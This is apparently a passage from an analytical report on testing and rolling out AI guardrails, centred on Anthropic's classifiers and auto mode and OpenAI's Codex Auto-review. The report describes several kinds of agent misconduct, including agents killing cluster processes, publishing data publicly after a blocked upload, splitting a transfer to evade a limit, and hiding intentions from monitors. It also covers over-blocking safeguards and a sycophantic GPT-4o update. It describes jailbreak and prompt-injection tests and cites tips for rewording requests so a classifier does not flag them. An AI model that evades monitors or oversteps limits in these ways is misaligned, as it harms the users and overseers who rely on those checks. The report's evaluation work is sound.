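The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's current term for AI, and the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks. A bank still has to decide what evidence would justify enforcing a guardrail on an AI agent.

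### Where the comparison fails

Credit testing works largely because loans go bad often and lenders find out when they do.

| Data | Cases with a recorded outcome | Bad outcomes | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monedo, accepted loans | 39,579 | About 15,400 | 39% |
| British lender, nearly all applicants | 12,208 | 4,226 | 35% |
| LendingClub, loans issued in 2012 | 53,367 | 8,644 | 16% |
| German bank, accepted loans | 4,000 | 169 | 4% |
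| Guardrail example, one month | None | 100, unrecorded | 0.01% |

The FDIC's manual describes a normal sample for building a scorecard as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The company in the example would need ten months to accumulate 1,000 harmful actions, and someone would have to identify each one. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, reject inference helped most when 2% to 5% of accepted loans were bad, and helped less when bad loans were rarer. Harmful actions in the example are 200 times rarer than the bottom of that range.

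Lenders also know what a mistake costs. On the average loan in the profit calculation, $375 at 17.33% interest, the lender earns $65 if the borrower repays. If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers half of the $440 owed, the lender loses $155. One default cancels the profit from about 2.4 good loans, so the lender should approve anyone whose probability of default is below about 30%. By contrast, the guardrail team's figure of 50 needless interruptions per harm is a judgment, and different harms would justify very different figures.

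A lender can also calculate the most it could lose in an experiment beforehand, because it knows how much each loan puts at risk. At $375 each, Monedo's 1,967 random approvals would have put about $740,000 at risk. A team that lets flagged agent actions go ahead often has no such limit on its losses.

Finally, most borrowers who default aren't trying to defeat the scorecard. Scorecards do become less accurate, but usually slowly enough to allow a year-long test. The FDIC lists economic changes, demographic shifts and new markets among the causes. People attacking a guardrail can change their methods within days of being blocked. A challenger that did well against last year's attacks might do badly against this year's, so a guardrail team can't simply copy a lender's timetable. Payment companies such as Stripe also face adversaries, but they get disputes within months and know the value of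 each payment.

Credit methods therefore transfer best to guardrails on actions that involve money. If an agent issues refunds, the company knows the amount of each one and may later discover which claims were false. It could run a proper champion–challenger test on small refunds and compare the outcomes with reviewers' judgments of the same cases. That would show how often reviewers misjudge refunds, but their error rate might differ for other actions, such as deleting files.

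## How Anthropic and OpenAI tested their guardrails

AI companies seldom learn which harmful requests or actions their guardrails let through. Anthropic and OpenAI have published test results for three guardrails. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction, and its auto mode checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's Auto-review checks the actions of its coding agent, Codex. For all three, the companies measured how often the guardrail blocks real traffic, but they looked for misses mainly through red-teaming and in planted or synthetic cases.

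### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built this guardrail with two stages. A probe, a small statistical model that reads the protected model's internal activity, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. Exchanges scoring above a threshold go to a larger classifier, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores. The shadow run covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe sent about 5,500 to the larger classifier, and the full system would have refused 50.

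These figures measure cost and disruption. The low escalation rate helped cut the running cost to about an eighth of the previous version's, and the flag rate limits how many harmless queries the system could refuse. But Cunningham and colleagues report no labels for the flagged queries, so we don't know what share of them were harmful. We also don't know how many of the 94,500 queries that the probe cleared were harmful. Sending a random sample of those to the larger classifier would at least have shown how often it flags queries that the probe clears.

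The results also show the value of testing on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of two earlier designs so that each refused 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's traffic, one design refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Testing only on the public chats would have overestimated both rates and missed the nearly twofold difference between the designs.

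The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the first published version of the classifiers, which refused 0.38% of queries. The drop is 32% when compared with Anthropic's later implementation of the same design, which refused 0.073%.

A shadow run can't show how well a guardrail withstands determined attackers, so that evidence comes from red-teaming. Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to get a protected model to answer eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers for detail. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. The testers found one such attack in about 198,000 attempts. The table compares this result with those for earlier designs and gives 95% intervals calculated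 from the published counts.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
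| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the older system's, but it is based on only one vulnerability. For a count of one, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 198 thousand attempts gives the interval in the last row, which easily includes the older rate of 0.0187. At that older rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. With twice as many attempts and only one more vulnerability, the interval would have excluded the older rate.

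Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a split this favourable to the newer ones would occur a little under 5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but there is almost none that the final one is harder to break than the two before it.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat attempts as independent. The testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so many attempts were presumably small variations on others. The campaigns also differed in the model being protected, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with grading guides. Anthropic counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. This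 excludes people who used the free access for other purposes, but it would also exclude a tester who rarely triggered the classifiers.

No tester got all eight questions answered in enough detail to count as a success. No tester in the bounty programme had succeeded against the previous design either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, which are methods that work on most questions in a field. They needed automated tools and substantial effort to do so.

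Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful exchanges through even if the classifiers worked perfectly. Such faults can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment, reports that Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that it had missed for eleven months and that affected its rating of chemical and biological risk. The flag rate could stay reassuringly low throughout such a gap.

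### Auto mode on real and synthetic actions

Auto mode replaces the prompts that ask Claude Code's users to approve each action. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage that reasons in writing rechecks any action the filter flags. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

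Anthropic measured both stages on three datasets:

| Data | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also roughly triples the misses.

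The false positive rate is the most precise of these figures. It corresponds to about 40 blocked actions, so sampling error alone would put the rate between 0.29% and 0.54%. But the actions all came from employees of one AI company, whose projects and habits may differ from those of its customers. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the running example, about 98% of the blocks made by a guardrail with these error rates would be mistakes.

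The rate per action also understates how often users notice the guardrail. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found a denial in about 10% of its sessions. A false positive rate of 0.4% would produce that share if each session had about 26 checked actions. Anthropic cites Gusto's figure as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure can't establish either claim because it would be the same if every denial were a mistake.

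The miss rate is much less certain, because it is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set and used it to decide what the classifier should read, so the miss rate on new cases of the same kind is likely to be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but let the action through because it wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code submission as permission to overwrite the submission's history, or treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

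### People and the classifier on the same commands

The 52 real cases include only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic's study with paid testers, who each saw one planted dangerous command, shows how much this can matter, because auto mode judged the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
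| **Auto mode blocked** | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| **Total** | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 11% of the commands overall. It missed six of the 143 that testers blocked (4%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%), so the commands that people caught were also easier for the classifier to catch. If Anthropic had tested auto mode only on commands that a tester had blocked, it would have measured a miss rate of 4% instead of 11%. The 17% miss rate from the 52 real cases may be too low for the same reason.

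The test is good evidence of how the classifier compares with people. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

It is less certain how far this applies to real work. The testers worked in a special environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were deliberately obvious, whereas the real misses involved subtle questions of consent. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

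Few users seem to work that way. In June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 48% of all command-line users had rules broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Manual approval, the existing safeguard, is therefore weak in practice.

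### Sessions under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

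It would be natural to conclude that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may not flag the same share of sessions in each mode. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
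| Flagged sessions, including all 63 | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The two modes are equally harmful in this example, yet the flagged sessions reproduce Anthropic's result exactly. This could happen if blocked actions made auto mode sessions look suspicious, causing the pipeline to flag more harmless ones. If the pipeline instead flagged a smaller share of auto mode sessions, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than in the published figures. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting the number of total and flagged sessions in each mode.

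Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. A developer might use auto mode for a side project but approve each action by hand when working on a live database. Anthropic had encouraged this by advising that auto mode shouldn't replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if both modes were equally good at stopping it, because more of those sessions would involve production data.

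The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Companies with strict data rules are probably less likely to agree, and they may also have the most to lose. This makes it harder to apply the result to other customers, even if the comparison is fair for the accounts it includes.

The grading could also favour auto mode. Auto mode's most common error was to infer consent that the user had not given, and the grader had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each action. If the grader makes the same error, it will record some of auto mode's misses as harm that the user requested, which the comparison leaves out. Human labels on a random sample from each mode would show whether this happens.

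Readers also can't judge the sampling error, because Anthropic published percentages without the number of sessions. With 500 sessions in each mode, the margin of error on the 3.9-point difference would be about 2.5 points, so the difference would be clear. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 5.6 points, larger than the difference itself. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the same selection problems would affect every level. A much better comparison would assign the default mode at random, which a staged release makes possible.

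### Auto-review and agreement with users

Codex normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it asks the user for approval. Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead, along with the conversation and the evidence from the tools Codex has used. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The second agent checked the other 720 and denied seven.

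To measure how often the reviewer blocks actions needlessly, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests that OpenAI's employees had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. They also report a figure of 99.93% for all actions, but most of those never reach the reviewer. Including them makes the guardrail look less disruptive but adds no information about how well it judges requests.

A guardrail's agreement with users is weak evidence of good judgment, because many people approve permission prompts out of habit. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless.

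Suppose users receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. They approve all 9,900 harmless requests and 86 of the dangerous ones, which is about the share that Anthropic's testers let through. Three very different reviewers would then get these scores on the 9,986 approved requests:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|---|
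| Makes no mistakes | 86 of 86 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.1% |
| Misses every dangerous request | 0 of 86 | 86 of 9,900 | 99.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 86 | 0 of 9,900 | 100% |

The best reviewer and a useless one could get the same score on this measure, and a reviewer that approves everything would score higher than both. The measure also leaves out the requests that users refused, which are the most likely to be dangerous. OpenAI's 99.1% does show that its reviewer would needlessly deny at most 0.9% of the requests that employees had approved. Only blind human review could show which denials of those requests were correct.

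Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic data, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous requests. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. It also denied 99.3% of cases in which outside text had hijacked the agent (prompt injection), but that figure covers only three categories of attack. Across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall was 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision. That may be right, but the severity labels would be more convincing if people had assigned them before anyone saw the reviewer's verdicts.

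A third test used whole runs of a misbehaving agent from a benchmark called MonitoringBench. The reviewer caught 96.1% of the runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. That includes rejecting a harmless action by mistake, or rejecting the last action when the first had already done the damage. By this measure, a reviewer that rejected 0.9% of requests at random would catch 36% of runs with 50 requests.

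Synthetic cases may also be easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic cases and 17% of real ones, though the two sets contained different kinds of harm. OpenAI has published no recall figure for real dangerous requests, so the equivalent gap for Auto-review is unknown. Neither the approval rate nor the recall figures cover harm an agent does inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in the snapshot took place. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could act there without review or make a request that looks harmless.

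### What agents did after denials

OpenAI's results show how agents respond to real denials, which a shadow run can't do. After more than half of these denials, Codex found an acceptable way to finish the work. In the snapshot, it switched to a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The older approval mode would have prompted users 720 times over the same 10,000 actions.

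The design encourages this behaviour. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons for a denial and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask. The software interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

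These responses affect how much a wrong block disrupts the user. Suppose the agents in the running example behaved like those in the snapshot, and a block that leads to a safe alternative doesn't disrupt the user at all. The 1,920 wrong blocks would cause only about 820 interruptions. If every correct block worked, the guardrail would be worthwhile if preventing one harm were worth more than about ten needless interruptions, instead of 24. But seven denials are far too few to rely on, since they are consistent with agents continuing safely after anywhere from 25% to 84% of denials.

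The share of harm that a block prevents is harder to work out, because Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the denied actions were dangerous. They also don't explain who judged the alternatives acceptable. If Codex found another way to cause the same harm, a reviewer that had misjudged the danger might have approved it. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer but hasn't published how often they occur.

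Anthropic gives examples instead of rates. Auto mode once stopped an agent inside the company from killing processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. It also blocked an agent that tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. After these blocks and a third that Anthropic describes, the agent either found a safer way or checked with the user. The examples show that a block can prevent serious damage, but Anthropic picked them, so they can't show how often that happens.

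User overrides are another possible source of evidence. A Codex user can approve one retry of a denied action, although the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. OpenAI tracks these overrides. Many probably involve actions that were wrongly denied, but users who approve by habit may also override correct denials. Overrides also miss wrong denials where the user accepts the agent's alternative instead.

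### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The updated version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

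Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but these figures combine the unseen attacks with those it had used to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the published changes imply that it fell to about 8%. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested both coding agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, repeating each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or less than one per 720 attempts. The models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode added.

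The same test was more informative about Auto-review. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review on, so the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Recall on OpenAI's own synthetic cases was much higher, at 99.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The outside test used a newer model and many browser tasks, and some attacks may have succeeded without a request reaching the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and selected its competitor's product for it, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

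METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions unchanged.

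## Turning on enforcement in stages

A guardrail that passes every test in shadow may still fail once its blocks take effect, because agents, users and attackers respond to blocks. A team can learn how they respond, and limit the damage if something goes wrong, by enforcing the guardrail for a few people before everyone else. In the running example, the company could move through five stages:

| Stage | What the team newly learns | What to watch | When to pause | How to reverse |
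|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | What the guardrail flags on live traffic | Flag rate, reviewed precision, latency, missing verdicts | A false alarm keeps recurring, or known-bad tests get through | Nothing to undo |
| Warning only | Whether people act on a flag | Warnings dismissed, requests reworded | Users dismiss correct warnings as often as wrong ones | Hide the warnings and keep logging |
| Enforcement for staff | What agents do after a block | Retries, other routes, overrides, abandoned tasks, added delay | A block causes damage, or staff switch the guardrail off | Return staff to shadow and restore lost work |
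| Enforcement for a random 5% of customers | What blocks cost customers | The same measures, plus appeals and departures | Ten flagged sessions in a day, or failed tasks up by more than 11 points | Return the 5% to shadow |
| General enforcement, with 5% of customers kept in shadow | Effects that take months | All of the above, plus fresh reviews of flags and misses | Precision falls below the break-even minimum | Restore the last version that worked |

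Before each stage, the team should write down its length, its stopping rule and the name of someone who can pause it without asking permission.

### Warnings and staff

With a warning, users learn that the guardrail would have blocked an action, but they can still go ahead. This disrupts them less than a block, but 24 of every 25 warnings in the example would be wrong, and users would soon dismiss them by habit. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands when the software asked for their approval. If users did no better with warnings, they would stop about 11 of the 80 flagged harmful actions. A warning that names a specific danger may work better than a routine prompt. To check, the team can have reviewers judge a sample of warnings, then compare how often users dismissed correct and incorrect ones. If users dismissed both equally often, the warnings are interrupting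 people without preventing harm.

Nobody sees warnings when an agent works unattended, so the team has to go straight to blocking in those sessions. Staff are a good group to start with because they can explain a wrong block to the developers the same day. OpenAI used Auto-review internally before releasing it. Trębacz and colleagues still monitor how often agents request to leave the sandbox, the reviewer's approval and rejection rates, added latency, user overrides, and the most frequently reviewed commands. The team should also record timeouts separately from denials, as OpenAI does in Codex, because a slow guardrail and an overly strict one need different fixes.

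If employees produced 2% of the traffic in the example, they would see about 40 blocks a month, one or two of them correct. They also have little reason to attack their own company's guardrail. The staff stage therefore tests for disruption but provides almost no evidence about harm.

### Comparing customers with and without enforcement

In the next stage, the company enforces the guardrail for a random 5% of customers and leaves it in shadow for the rest. Suppose the month's million actions come from 250,000 sessions, and 2,000 of these contain one flag each. The enforced group then has about 12,500 sessions, 100 of them with a block.

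Comparing all sessions in the two groups is too weak a test to detect the harm from wrong blocks. If a wrong block raises a task's chance of failing from 10% to 30%, the 96 wrong blocks cause about 19 extra failures. That adds 0.15 percentage points to the group's failure rate, but the margin of error is about 0.5 points. The team would not detect the difference and might conclude that blocks do no damage.

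Comparing only flagged sessions is much more sensitive, as in the earlier test that blocked a random share of flags. With 100 blocked sessions and about 1,900 in which the flagged action went ahead, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points. The team still needs to compare all sessions to measure latency, because the guardrail delays every action it checks, including those it allows.

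This result can change the decision to enforce. If a failed task is as bad as five needless interruptions, a 20-point rise in failures makes the average wrong block twice as bad. One harm is then as bad as 25 wrong blocks instead of 50. If enforcement prevents three-quarters of the flagged harm, the guardrail needs a precision of 5.1% to be worthwhile, but its precision is 4%. On the same assumptions, enforcement does more harm than good once wrong blocks raise the failure rate by more than about 11 points, the limit in the table. A cautious team would pause as soon as its estimate passed 11 points, without waiting for the margin of error to shrink.

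Daily monitoring needs a simpler rule. With 100 flagged sessions a month, the enforced group has three or four a day. Ten or more in a day would happen by chance only about once in 400 days if the sessions were independent, so it probably means something has broken. Checking an ordinary 95% significance test every day would have a more than one-in-four chance of raising a false alarm within a month, even if enforcement changed nothing.

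Once the guardrail is enforced generally, keeping one group in shadow lets the team measure slower effects, such as customers leaving. In the example, about four flagged harmful actions a month would go ahead in that group. This is a form of random release and needs the same limits, so the guardrail should block the most dangerous actions for everyone. If attackers learn to disguise their requests, misses will rise in both the shadow and enforced groups and the difference between them may stay the same, so the team also has to track the number of misses over time.

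### What agents do after a block

Ahad and colleagues give the most detailed account of how blocks affect an agent's work. They ran 14 tasks with the AttriGuard guardrail on and off, with no added outside text, with text that agreed with the user's request, and with text that conflicted with it. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 420 runs.

| Outside text | Outcome | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
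|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Chosen unauthorised outcome occurred | 17 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| Conflicting | User's authorised outcome occurred | 38 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| None | Task completed | 46 of 70 | 39 of 70 |
| Agreeing | Task completed | 60 of 70 | 50 of 70 |

The guardrail reduced unauthorised outcomes by 21.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 42.9. The interval is wide because the five runs of each task resemble one another, so the study has 14 independent cases instead of 70. Completions on clean tasks fell from 46 to 39, but this loss is less certain, and Ahad and colleagues give no interval for it. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of about 16 points either side of the 10-point drop, and the net loss of seven completions could have come from two tasks.

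If both effects are real, whether the guardrail is worth having depends on how often conflicting text appears. If it appears in one run in 100, then over 10,000 runs the guardrail would prevent about 21 unauthorised outcomes, but about 990 fewer tasks would be completed, or 46 for each outcome prevented. An evaluation that used only attacks would have found the benefit but none of the lost tasks.

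The runs with conflicting text also suggest that wrong blocks do more damage than correct ones. The agent went on to do what the user had authorised after 12 of 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, but the user did not get the intended outcome after any of the nine blocks on authorised actions. These are small numbers, but a team whose blocks are 96% wrong should check for the same pattern before treating a wrong block as just an interruption.

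A block can also weaken the guardrail. In the version of AttriGuard that the researchers tested, a block that returned only empty results could make the software skip its usual check on the agent's next actions. Of 168 sensitive actions in the guarded runs, 18 went ahead unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. A shadow run can't reveal such a bug because the faulty code runs only after a block. During the staff stage, a team can look for it by planting a known-bad test action right after a block.

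### Counting attempts and completed harms

Once blocks take effect, agents no longer complete every harmful action they attempt. Suppose agents were completing 100 harmful actions a month. In the month after general enforcement begins, they attempt 130, including retries and new routes to the same result, and the guardrail blocks 100 and misses 30. A team that counts blocks will report 100 harms prevented, but enforcement prevented only 70, because completed harms fell from 100 to 30. If the team counts only completed harms, it will miss the rise in attempts, which would matter a great deal if the guardrail failed.

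*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* measured both attempted and completed violations. Two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, handled transfers in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. The gap described earlier, between Llama's 82% attempted and 41% completed violations, came from requests that required arithmetic first. The researchers attribute the gap to enforcement.

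That conclusion doesn't follow from the design. The researchers counted attempted violations in runs where the software blocked them, and counted completed violations in separate runs where it let them through. Blocking can't explain the lower number of completed violations, because nothing was blocked in those runs. Llama may have attempted fewer violations there, or some attempts may have failed for other reasons. The study still gives teams a good reason to keep both counts, but they should take them from the same sessions and link each blocked action to what the agent did next.

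The study also shows how an agent can get around a rule without raising either count. When a user asked for a $2,000 transfer in a run without blocks, the agent made two transfers of $1,000. A guardrail that compared each transfer with the limit would have recorded no attempt and no violation. Reviewers would find this only by reading whole sessions. The scenarios were stress tests in a single simulated setting, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

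### Users and attackers adapt

Users who meet too many obstacles find ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval prompts led some Codex users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had written rules allowing every command that begins with "python", and such a command can run almost any program. Wrong blocks could lead users to do the same things. A team should therefore record users' permission settings before and after each stage. Turning enforcement off again won't undo these changes, because someone who wrote a broad rule in the first week will probably still have it months later.

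Other users reword their requests. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) advises developers whose work sets off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifier to write "credential-leak" instead of "token exfiltration", to start new sessions for security work, and to move instructions into a file. Vaughan doesn't report how well this works. If it does work, the flag rate will fall without the guardrail becoming more accurate, and attackers can use the same tricks. The team can look for flagged requests that are soon followed by a similar, unflagged request from the same user, then have reviewers read a sample of the pairs.

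Some users leave, which can make a guardrail look better. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If half of the 1,920 wrong blocks in the example fell on 20 customers and all 20 left, wrong blocks would drop by half with no change to the guardrail. To avoid this error, the team should compare customers by the group it first assigned them to, including those who left or turned the guardrail off.

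Users who stay may check the agent's work less carefully. This does little harm if they were already approving everything by habit. But someone who caught 95% of dangerous commands by reading each one will let through more than twice as many if they rely instead on a guardrail that misses 11%. A drop in how often users themselves interrupt the agent would be an early sign of less careful checking.

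Attackers have the strongest incentive to adapt and can do so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. By 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was minor, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A false positive rate measured in shadow before the launch would no longer have applied three weeks later.

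Anthropic plans for some of this adaptation by setting its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only this "safety margin". In terms of the break-even formula, the company accepts lower precision to have fewer serious misses after attackers adapt. This is reasonable when one miss could be catastrophic, but a team that does it should say so, because the guardrail would look badly tuned to anyone who saw only the flag log.

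### Safeguards that flagged too much

Fable 5's biology safeguard shows how severely such a margin can affect users. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the company had deliberately blocked almost every biology query and sent it to a less capable model. A stopping rule set at 5% of all sessions would never have been triggered, even though the safeguard made the model nearly useless to people with biology questions. Stopping rules should therefore apply to each main type of user as well as to the total.

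Anthropic replaced that classifier on 7 August, after rewriting its rules with expert advice and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through.

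Vaughan reports that a Codex release on 9 July 2026 changed the instructions for Auto-review, which then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version on 13 July. In the release note that Vaughan quotes, OpenAI confirms "a prompting regression" but doesn't specify which actions Auto-review had wrongly denied. If Vaughan's account is right, a short shadow run of the new instructions would probably have caught the fault, because developers upload code constantly. Changing a live guardrail's prompt creates a new guardrail, which should go through the stages again, though more quickly.

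To reverse a change, a team may need to restore more than the old prompt. OpenAI's repair restored the earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour together. The fix came in a new release of installed software, so it presumably reached people only when they updated. A setting on the company's servers would let a team switch everyone back at once. The team should rehearse the switch during the staff stage. It should normally switch to the last version that worked, because returning to shadow would let through two or three flagged harmful actions a day in the example.

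Users can report wrong blocks only if they know about them. Fable 5 originally gave weaker help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After protests, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly go to another model and that software using Claude would receive a reason. Hidden blocks give attackers less to learn from, but they also produce no appeals or overrides, so a team could wrongly conclude that the blocks are accurate.

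### Why a quiet stage proves little

A small test can go well because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that offline tests had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well.

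User approval was a poor measure here because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI has since committed to stopping launches based on experts' concerns or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good.

The rollout's stages were too short to give users much protection. OpenAI began on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday, but it didn't clearly see the problem until Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A stage protects people only if it lasts longer than the team needs to notice a problem. With agent actions, a lost branch may go unnoticed for weeks, so a stage of a day or two is far too short.

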